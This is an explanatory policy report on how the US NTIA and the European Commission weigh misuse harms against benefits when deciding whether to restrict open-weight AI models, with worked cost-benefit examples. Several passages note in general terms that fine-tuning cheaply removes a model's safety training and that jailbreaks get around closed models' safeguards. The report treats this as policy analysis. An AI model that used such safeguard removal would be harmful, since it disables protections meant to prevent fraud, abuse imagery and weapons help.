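# How Governments Value Misuse Harms in Cost-Benefit Analyses of Open-Weight AI Models

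## What does a government weigh when it decides whether to restrict open-weight models?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have all released such models. These models give researchers and small firms a tool they could not afford to build, but they also give it to people who mean harm. A government deciding whether to restrict these releases has to weigh the harm a restriction would prevent against the useful work it would block.

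Governments have routinely used cost-benefit analysis for decades on matters such as pollution and road safety, but they have seldom applied it in full to open-weight models. The main official studies are a 2024 report by a US agency and the European Commission's assessments of its own AI legislation. Both put little or no monetary value on misuse harm, the damage people deliberately cause by using a model for fraud, cyberattacks, abuse images or weapons.

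### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, explains in its 2024 report that a developer produces the weights by training the model on many examples. Adapting a trained model usually takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one, so anyone who has the weights has most of what the developer paid for.

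Many developers keep their weights private and run the model on their own servers, which customers reach through a web page or an application programming interface (API). Because every request goes through those servers, the developer can refuse it, look for patterns of abuse, close an account or correct the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computer or a rented one. This is useful to hospitals and banks, which need not send confidential data to the developer, but it also means the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model.

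Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the cost and effort of changing a model's behavior this way as minimal, and cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models with prompts known as jailbreaks, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs. NTIA nonetheless concluded that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards of this kind overall. Because closed models can be misused too, a cost-benefit analysis should credit a restriction only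 with preventing the additional misuse that open weights allow.

A developer can delete a released model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but it cannot take the release back, because people who already have copies can pass them on. In December 2023, Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that has no central operator who could shut it down. Licenses offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license terms forbade. The largest models, however, are more likely to run in commercial data centers, and NTIA treats size as a factor in whether takedown requests and other legal tools can work. A government may therefore keep some control over how a very large model is used, even after it can no longer control the copies.

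A government that holds back a release this year can allow it next year, but it cannot undo a release it has already allowed.

### The steps of a cost-benefit analysis

A White House primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, sets out numbered steps for US agencies, and European practice is broadly similar. The analyst first states the problem that calls for action and the options for addressing it. For open-weight models, a government could ban release, leave it unrestricted, require tests beforehand, allow access to widen in stages as evidence comes in, or limit the weights to vetted researchers.

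The analyst next sets the baseline, which is what would happen without the policy. Most of the difficulty with open-weight models arises in this step. Criminals already have search engines, closed models and older open-weight models, and a new rule removes none of these. The analyst therefore has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to the risk from those sources. The analyst also has to choose how many years to look ahead.

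The analyst then lists the effects of each option compared with the baseline, and where possible puts a money value on them. Amounts that fall in later years count for less, through a yearly discount rate. For the effects of a harm that may or may not happen, the calculation takes this form:

**benefit of a restriction = (probability of harm without it − probability of harm with it) × size of the loss**

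In a hypothetical case, criminals have a 3 percent chance of shutting down a hospital network in a given year if a developer publishes a certain model. If a restriction stops the release, the chance is still 2 percent because the criminals have other tools. A shutdown would cause a loss of $200 million, so the restriction is worth (0.03 − 0.02) × $200 million, or $2 million a year. If it costs developers and users $5 million a year, its costs exceed its benefits. An analyst who forgot the 2 percent baseline and credited the restriction with removing the whole 3 percent risk would value it at $6 million a year and approve it.

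Small changes in the inputs can change the result considerably. If some attackers respond to the restriction by switching to a comparable foreign model, so that the chance with the restriction in place is 2.5 percent, the benefit halves to $1 million. If analysts can only estimate the loss as between $50 million and $1 billion, the benefit under the original probabilities is between $500,000 and $10 million, which could be below or above the $5 million cost. Analysts deal with this uncertainty by reporting the range, or by assigning probabilities to the values within it, instead of giving a single figure.

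For harms that happen many times a year, such as fraud, the analysis uses the expected number of incidents instead of a probability. A rule that cut frauds from 10,000 a year to 9,800, at an average loss of $3,000, would have a benefit worth $600,000 a year. A full analysis adds up these benefits across every kind of harm and compares the total with the rule's costs.

Those costs include the lost benefits of openness, which are also hard to price. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight advanced AI contributes to the economy, so they used related cases, such as a 2021 European Commission study that valued open science at €65–95 billion a year for the EU's economy and a 2024 estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 percent to national output in the long run. These totals cover whole fields of activity. Restricting a few of the most capable models would forgo a much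 smaller part, which the analyst has to estimate against the same baseline as the harm.

Economists do not recommend cost-benefit analysis for every rule. In *Reforming regulation*, an October 2026 proposal for the Hamilton Project, Leiserson argues that it misleads when applied to taxes and social benefits, because it counts money that moves from one group to another as neither a net cost nor a net benefit. Leiserson thinks it works better for many environmental regulations. A rule on open weights looks more like the environmental case, because the developer publishes something useful and part of the damage falls on strangers who had no say.

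### Effects in money, in numbers and in words

An analyst can monetize an effect, which means expressing it in money so that it can be added to other effects. If no price is available, the analyst may still count the effect, for instance in deaths or break-ins. If the effect can't be counted either, the analyst can only describe it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recently moved health effects from the top of this scale to the bottom. For about thirty years, the agency estimated the health effects of its air-quality rules and gave them a money value. It valued deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small risk reductions that add up to one fewer expected death. In January 2026, the EPA issued a rule on gas turbine emissions without quantifying or monetizing its health effects, citing uncertainty at several points in the estimates.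 Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) object in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that readers now see small monetized costs and savings for business but no figure for illness and death.

Their objection applies to any harm that an analysis describes but does not quantify. Officials may call such a harm grave and may let it decide the outcome, but it adds no more to the calculated total than a harm valued at zero.

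Gaps like this are common in US regulatory analyses. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) uses the government's own annual reports to show that analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some do not quantify any benefits. Robinson could not say how much of this was due to missing data, lack of time, weak enforcement or fear of undercutting a policy the administration favors. A missing figure for AI misuse therefore does not by itself suggest that officials treated AI differently from other issues.

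### Three kinds of official document

How much a missing figure matters depends on what sort of document it is missing from.

| Document | Purpose | Duty to monetize |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | Informs a later decision | None, unless the body that commissions it asks for money values |
| US regulatory impact analysis | Tests a major federal rule | Yes, where the agency can do so |
| European Commission impact assessment | Supports a proposal for EU law | Expected where feasible and proportionate |

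NTIA's 2024 report is advisory. President Biden asked for it in Executive Order 14110, which called for an analysis of the "potential benefits, risks, and implications" of powerful models with widely available weights. No rule required the agency to quantify these, and it described them in words.

A regulatory impact analysis must meet a stricter standard. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations and to show that the benefits justify the costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews these analyses. Its 2003 guidance applied mainly to rules with an economic impact of $100 million a year or more. A binding federal limit on publishing the weights of leading models would probably meet that threshold.

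The European Commission writes an impact assessment before it proposes a law with significant effects. Its staff compare several options, including no new EU action, and an internal board checks the assessment's quality. The assessment covers the Commission's draft. The European Parliament and the member states then negotiate changes, so the law they pass can contain duties whose costs and benefits the Commission never estimated.

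### Which US guidance is in force

US agencies follow OMB's Circular A-4 when they conduct regulatory analysis. OMB issued the version now in force on September 17, 2003, and reinstated it in 2025 after briefly replacing it. In November 2023, OMB (2023) announced a new version that superseded and rescinded the old one. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and was to apply to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate its predecessor. OMB did so by memorandum on February 12. The White House list of OMB memoranda, whose latest entry is dated June 24, 2026, shows no further change to the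 circular.

Two differences between the versions bear directly on misuse, and the first is the discount rate. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) gives 7 percent as the default in the 2003 text, with 3 percent as a lower alternative; the final 2023 text used 2 percent. If a restriction would prevent a $100 million loss ten years from now, that loss is worth about $51 million today at 7 percent, $74 million at 3 percent and $82 million at 2 percent. Since a published model stays available indefinitely, much of the harm from its release may lie years ahead, and the 2003 rates give that harm less weight.

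The other difference is how they treat effects abroad. Cordes explains that agencies working under the 2003 text concentrate on benefits and costs to people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, while OMB in 2023 was more willing to count global effects. If a model published by an American company helps a criminal in one foreign country rob a victim in another, the victim's loss belongs outside the main total under the current guidance.

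Executive Order 12866 is still in force, but the 2025 order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs with the savings. Fraas and colleagues argue that this in effect replaces the comparison of costs and benefits with a narrower one of costs and cost savings. Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reports that an October 2025 memorandum from OMB's regulatory review office also frees agencies from quantifying certain benefits of deregulation, including "increases in the scope of private freedom".

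A restriction on open weights would do badly under such a test because nearly all its benefits are prevented harms. But the test might not apply. The 2025 order exempts regulations that concern a military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs function. If an agency restricted the publication of weights on security grounds, its rule could therefore be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement, though a consumer-protection rule with the same content normally would not be.

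## How did the 2024 US report weigh the risks and benefits?

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful open-weight models and report with policy recommendations. NTIA took on the task. It requested comments in February 2024, held two public events, and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict their release for now.

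NTIA based its findings largely on 332 written comments and its meetings with experts. The commenters included companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Databricks, and groups that deal with harm from misuse, such as Thorn. Databricks argued that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks even for the most advanced models. Thorn reported that offenders were already using open models to make sexual images of children. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to have export controls ready in case open models became capable of serious biological harm, but it did not ask for them immediately. NTIA also drew on published research but presented no experiments of its own.

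### Which models NTIA covered

The executive order limited the task to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as AI models that are trained on broad data, work in many contexts and have at least tens of billions of parameters. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. NTIA used a cutoff of 10 billion parameters.

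That limit left out many models that people were already misusing. In mid-2024, no open-weight image generator had more than 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which can produce sexual images of children, has 860 million. Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins, has about 7 billion. Size was also becoming a worse guide to ability, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several tests. NTIA acknowledged the problem, and for social harms it extrapolated from models below the limit.

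The agency divided its review into five categories: public safety; geopolitics; social well-being; competition, innovation and research; and uncertainty about future risks and benefits. Most misuse harms fall under public safety, which covers weapons and cyberattacks, and social well-being, which covers abuse images and disinformation.

### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

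1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It is greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released.

To see how much these conditions can remove, suppose criminals use a newly released model to write the messages for 1,000 successful frauds in a year, with an average loss of $3,000 per fraud.

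| Step | Frauds removed | Frauds left | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frauds committed with the new model | – | 1,000 | $3 million |
| Criminals could have used a closed model | 600 | 400 | $1.2 million |
| Criminals could have used search engines, copied templates or smaller models | 250 | 150 | $450,000 |
| Criminals could have used an older open-weight model | 100 | 50 | $150,000 |

The marginal harm is $150,000, a twentieth of the total. It also depends heavily on guesses about what the criminals would otherwise have done. If closed models could have replaced the new one in 500 frauds instead of 600, and the other deductions stayed the same, the marginal harm would triple to $450,000.

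NTIA considered the third condition most relevant to policies that restrict access to weights, since a restriction cannot recall weights that are already public. Other policies can also reduce harm from older models, so an analyst valuing a better spam filter, for example, would have no reason to subtract the 100 frauds that criminals could have committed with an older model.

The same conditions apply to benefits. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company gains something from open weights that a closed model cannot offer. But if an older open-weight model would work just as well, the new release adds no benefit for the hospital. A shop that could buy an equally good chatbot from a closed provider gains only the difference in price and convenience.

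NTIA used marginal risk to avoid restrictions on open-weight models that were "unduly stricter" than those on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Most commenters who addressed this approach agreed with it, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla.

### Where the marginal test came from

The idea was only a few months old. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces it to a policy brief that invited policymakers to compare open models with closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned it into a method. The paper's 25 authors came from universities, research groups, and organizations with an interest in openness, such as Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face.

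They adapted their six-step method from computer security. The analyst first names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then works out how much of the harm already happens without open models and what defenses exist. Next, the analyst presents evidence of what open models add to the harm and considers how easily defenses could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

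Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. They found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. The marginal risk may be small, or nobody may have measured it properly, and anyone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know which is true.

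They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low as of February 2024. They knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, attackers already had free tools for these searches, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In reaching this conclusion, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the latest tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance toward attackers.

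Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with little skill could use it. Developers of closed image generators could enforce safeguards, but users of open ones could easily remove them. Kapoor and colleagues still did not think that restricting the underlying models would work, because many could already run on a phone or laptop. They favored acting against the specially adapted models and the distribution of the images. A high marginal risk therefore does not always justify restricting weights, because the restriction may come too late to reduce it.

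NTIA took its first two conditions from this work and made existing open weights a separate third condition. It did not apply all six steps to each risk in its own report. It also could not use the method to reach a decision, because Kapoor and colleagues say that the method provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out dangers nobody has yet thought of.

### What NTIA found on weapons, cyberattacks and abuse images

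NTIA stated in July 2024 that no model then available, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. Elsewhere in the report, the agency was less certain and called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines unclear. In an endnote, it mentioned a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also warned that future models might pose a risk if they were trained on confidential or specialized data or became much better at multi-step reasoning.

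Because of later results, the 2024 statement can't be assumed to describe current models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A high score does not prove that a novice could make a weapon, because, as NTIA pointed out, that also takes materials, equipment and laboratory expertise.

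NTIA said the marginal risk of cyberattacks "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception. Attackers may already have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. But free hacking tools had been spreading for years, and some criminals might keep using methods that already worked. NTIA also counted it as a benefit that companies can adapt open-weight models to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

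The finding on abuse images was much firmer. NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, compared with both closed models and older technology. Making realistic fakes had once taken skill and time with photo-editing software, but a user with an open model needed only a set of pictures of the victim. Users could make a practically unlimited number of images, which could overwhelm the police and the staff who remove such material from websites. Someone had also used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but developers of closed models could block requests more easily.

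This finding is not fully consistent with NTIA's own rules. The models used to make the images had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and under the second condition a risk is not marginal if models that small pose it equally. If NTIA had applied the condition strictly, it would have excluded the clearest existing harm. The agency included it anyway, but later observed that restricting models above the size limit would not affect the ones offenders were using.

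The evidence on political deepfakes and disinformation was mixed. NTIA noted that people could already make deepfakes with closed models, and that some researchers think the main obstacle to a disinformation campaign is distributing content rather than the cost of producing it. NTIA was also unsure how much foreign militaries gained from American open-weight models compared with their own research.

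### The missing prices

NTIA did not assign a monetary value to any misuse harm in the main text or the 286 endnotes. It did not estimate the losses from AI-assisted fraud, the cost of a cyberattack or the damage to a victim of abuse images. The agency said the government might have to spend more on cyber defense if it left models unrestricted, but gave no amount.

The report's dollar figures concern the AI industry and research. They include $2.6 billion that a task force requested for a national AI research resource, more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024, and about $100 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. One figure bears directly on misuse, the less than $200 that researchers spent to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2. But that is what it would cost an attacker and doesn't measure what victims would lose.

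The largest sum in the report relates to the benefits of openness, and the report gives no monetary figure for the harm. NTIA says that sharing open-source software has added "trillions" to the global economy, citing a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper. This figure is for software in general, and the agency did not use it to value open-weight models. Most of it would not meet the agency's own three conditions, because software that people already have is not a benefit of the next model release.

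NTIA said that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of future models' performance. That is true, as the fraud example suggests, because the answer depends on what criminals would do in a world that nobody observes. But the agency could have given a range and didn't, even for abuse images, a harm it was confident was already happening.

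The report did not quantify most of the benefits either. It described how open weights help small companies enter markets, let outside researchers examine models for bias and safety problems, and strengthen ties with allies that favor openness. The agency qualified some of these benefits. For example, it said open weights were unlikely to increase competition much among developers of the most advanced models, because few organizations can afford the computing power. In its summary, the agency said models were changing too quickly for it to conclude whether the marginal risks outweighed the benefits.

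### Three options and a verdict

NTIA compared three broad policies.

| Policy | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict weights | Makes it harder for malicious users to adapt models, for instance to design biological weapons; may slow rival states | Hinders safety research and outside scrutiny; may drive investment abroad; fails if other countries publish similar models; may conflict with the First Amendment |
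| Monitor, and prepare to act | Gives the government time to build expertise; keeps the benefits of openness; allows more targeted measures | Costs public money; burdens companies, especially small ones; may expose confidential information; may achieve little if done badly |
| Accept or promote openness | Places the least regulatory burden on developers; helps small businesses and academic researchers | Limits the government's ability to understand and reduce risks; may make misuse worse |

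The first option covers very different measures, including a ban on publication, export controls, licenses and staged releases. NTIA noted that narrow restrictions might have smaller downsides than broad ones, but it did not compare the individual measures. It also did not estimate the size of any effect, so it could not show, for example, that the loss to safety research outweighed the reduction in weapons risk.

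NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them because it found insufficient evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. In practice this favors release, because developers can publish weights while the government waits for evidence. NTIA defended the choice by arguing that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the matter.

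The agency also said that later restrictions should require "significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. This standard is stricter than that of Executive Order 12866, which requires only that the benefits of a rule justify its costs. A restriction that prevented $12 million in harm and cost $10 million could meet the order's standard but fail NTIA's, depending on how large a margin "substantially" requires, which the agency did not specify.

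### The policymaking runway

NTIA admitted that if the government waited for evidence to justify a restriction, that evidence might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model, and the release could not be undone. It proposed watching closed models for early warning. Leading closed models gain capabilities before open-weight models do, and NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". In that time, officials could test the closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do, and act before anyone published the weights.

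Commenters in 2024 disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about 18 months. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open image generators, said the delay had shrunk from about 28 months for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about eight months for GPT-3.5. Meta thought nobody could give a general estimate.

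The length of the runway, the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it, matters because governments act slowly. If the runway is eight months and officials need a year to test a capability and write a rule, open-weight models will have the capability four months before the rule takes effect. If an open-weight model gains the capability first, there is no runway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore reserves outside audits and the most intensive pre-release testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones.

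The plan also depended on staff and expertise that the government did not have. NTIA said the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, and much of its recommendation was about building that capacity.

### A decision grid without money

In an appendix, NTIA showed how officials might use monitoring to choose a response, using the example of the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Officials would track how much education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. The table below lists one or more possible responses for each combination of the two. W means restricting open weights and access to closed models, M means restricting the materials, and F means security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API.

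| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | W, M or F | W, M or F | W, M or F | M or F |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | M |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | W | W | Do nothing | Do nothing |

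NTIA illustrated the grid with a hypothetical case in which tests show that a model lets someone with a master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. Officials would consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, officials would do nothing. If a later model helped hobbyists make the weapon despite that regulation, the response under the grid would be to restrict models. NTIA left the real thresholds to specialists.

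A grid like this lets officials agree on a response before an emergency. They can also test how much a model helps people with different levels of training, which is easier than estimating the yearly chance of an attack. But the grid omits the number of people a weapon would kill, the probability that someone would use it, and the cost of the response. A weapon likely to kill five people falls into the same cell as one likely to kill 5,000 if both require the same education and materials. The grid also doesn't distinguish a restriction that affects one specialized model from one that affects hundreds of widely used models.

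Officials who set the thresholds would still have to make the same trade-off as in a cost-benefit analysis, but the grid would record their judgment without the reasons that such an analysis includes. For example, if they restrict models that enable hobbyists to make a weapon but not models that enable only people with doctorates to do so, they are judging that the risk from the larger group outweighs the downsides of restriction and the risk from the smaller group does not.

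### Criticisms of the marginal test

The most serious objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even though each looks acceptable compared with the last. It proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then holding that threshold steady.

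Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1 percent and each new open-weight model adds 0.2 percentage points. If the government intervenes only when a single release adds at least 0.5 points, it won't stop any of the first ten releases, which together triple the chance to 3 percent. If it instead capped the total chance at 2 percent, it would stop the sixth release.

The case of gpt-oss-120b suggests that this could happen in practice. Other open-weight models already did about as well on the biological test, so an analyst applying the third condition would have concluded that restricting OpenAI's model would prevent little biological risk. The same reasoning would have applied to each of the other models, even though all of them were approaching expert level.

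NTIA anticipated the objection, saying that using marginal risk did not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe systems exist, and that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models. But it did not change its three conditions. The grid in the appendix comes closer to solving the problem, because its thresholds depend on what people can do with a model and do not change when another developer releases one. The problem returns when officials decide whether to restrict access, because they must again ask whether marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

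The third condition is still correct for a decision about a single model. If nine similar models are already public, blocking the tenth prevents only the harm the tenth would add. But judging a long series of releases only in this way is a mistake. In the example above, an agency that ran ten separate analyses would value each restriction at 0.2 percentage points. If it instead analyzed a permanent rule once, before the first release, it would value the rule at up to 2 points, minus whatever attackers could gain from models outside the rule's reach. An agency can use the marginal test and avoid this mistake if it evaluates the rule as a whole.

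Another criticism is about when analysts compare risks and benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a test at release cannot settle how much harm a model will cause, because users can later fine-tune it and weaken its protections further. Stronger reasoning also makes misuse more practical if a model can still be jailbroken, as DeepSeek's R1 could. The framework proposes repeating the comparison when predefined triggers occur. NTIA's continuous monitoring would serve a similar purpose, but if the weights are already public, a bad result could lead only to measures other than restricting them, such as controls on materials or better defenses.

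More than two years after NTIA's report, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models.

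## What did the EU's impact assessments put a price on?

The European Commission was under more pressure than NTIA to monetize harm when it proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated in euros what the law would cost companies but gave no figure for the harm it would prevent.

The assessment treated AI as a product that a company sells for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants or driving a car. The main dangers were that the product would discriminate, fail or injure someone. Deliberate misuse received little attention, even from the public. The Commission received 390 written comments on the main concerns about AI and counted at least two that mentioned intentional abuse. Parliament and the member states later added rules for open-weight models to the same law, so this assessment is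 the closest thing those rules have to an economic basis.

### The five options

The Commission compared five options with a baseline of no new EU law. The costs below are its maximum estimates for 2025, and the last column shows how well it expected each option to keep AI safe and protect people's rights.

| Option | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification | Effectiveness compared with the baseline |
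|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Voluntary label | €0–3 billion | None | No better |
| 2: Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate | Partially better |
| 3: Mandatory requirements for high-risk uses | €100–500 million | About €100 million | Better |
| 3+: Option 3, with voluntary codes for other uses | €100–500 million, plus any voluntary spending | Slightly over €100 million | Better |
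| 4: Mandatory requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion | Much better |

The Commission chose option 3+. It thought option 4 would protect people best but rejected it as disproportionate and not cost-effective.

### How the Commission estimated costs

The cost figures came from a study that the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that each requirement would create for a company. They estimated the hours for each task from German government reference tables and multiplied them by a wage of €32 an hour, adding the cost of outside purchases and extra staff where needed. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

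| Requirement | Cost per system | How the Commission treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Listed separately, as a running cost for users |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for companies that follow normal practice |
| **Total** | **€29,277** | **€10,780 counted** |

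The full €29,277 is about 17 percent of the development cost. The Commission left out the costs of robustness and accuracy because a company has to make sure its product works whether or not a law requires it. It then took about a third off the remaining €10,780 for other things that companies would do anyway. That left €6,000–7,000 per system, which the Commission estimated at 4–5 percent of the development cost.

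To get a total for the EU, the Commission applied that percentage to the highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and got about €3 billion. It assumed that 5–15 percent of applications would count as high-risk, which brought the total down to €100–500 million. This share was a guess because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

The European Commission acknowledged that these cost estimates were uncertain but used them anyway. It rounded the study's figures because they "really are only rough estimates", and it kept the €32 wage although companies had objected that it was too low.

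### The benefits table

An annex to the assessment summarizes the benefits of the chosen option.

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

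The Commission used "not directly quantifiable" for amounts that someone could in theory calculate with much more data or many assumptions. It used "not quantifiable" for amounts that were impossible to calculate, and gave the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example.

That example covers only half of the first row, which also includes safety. Elsewhere in the assessment, the Commission said it wanted to minimize "death, injury and material damages". Material damage already has a price. Regulators have long put money values on deaths, and the Commission has priced child sexual abuse and cyberattacks in other impact assessments. It may have lacked the data to predict how many injuries the AI Act would prevent, but in that case the right label was "not directly quantifiable".

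The assessment mentions one very large economic benefit in a footnote, citing a European Parliament study which suggested that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the EU's output and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The benefits table omits these figures. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the version a busy minister would be most likely to read, describes the benefits only in words but gives the main costs in euros.

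### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The European Commission's internal quality board, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviewed the assessment twice. The Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both opinions.

The Board's first opinion, in December 2020, was negative, so staff had to revise and resubmit the assessment. The Board found three significant shortcomings. Staff had not made clear how the law would fit with other AI initiatives, especially planned liability rules. They had described the legal form of the options but not their precise content, and had not explained why they discarded some alternatives. They had also not shown how large the costs would be for the kinds of AI the law would regulate, or whether those costs could keep small companies out of the market.

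Among other requests, the Board asked staff to justify the list of banned practices, explain how they would reliably identify high-risk systems, consider whether some AI would be developed outside Europe, and describe what success would look like. Staff defined success as no violations of safety or fundamental rights and rapid uptake of AI based on widespread trust. They gave no baseline number of violations for measuring progress.

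The Board's second opinion, in March 2021, was positive, and its remaining criticism was again about costs. It asked staff to explain their methods and sources, to say why their figures differed from those in the supporting study, and to discuss how far support for small companies would offset the costs. Staff expanded the annexes in response.

The Board did not ask for a monetary value for any benefit in either opinion. It attached the draft's summary tables to its second opinion and noted the "estimated costs and benefits" in them, although no benefit had an estimate. The Board's scrutiny made the costs more transparent, but the four benefit entries are the same in the draft and the final assessment.

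### The dispute over €31 billion

The public debate that followed was also about costs. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS replied that Mueller had misused its study, probably by multiplying the 17 percent compliance cost by the highest forecast of all AI investment in the EU. The forecasts for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €182 billion, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion, which supports this explanation.

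CEPS identified two errors in this calculation. The main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, which its study by Renda and colleagues put at 10 percent of the total, and many companies already did some of what the law would require. With both corrections, the study's yearly figures add up to about €2.4 billion for the same five years, or €4.4 billion with the cost of having systems checked. CEPS acknowledged that researchers could reasonably argue for higher or lower figures. The high-risk requirements did not apply in any of those years.

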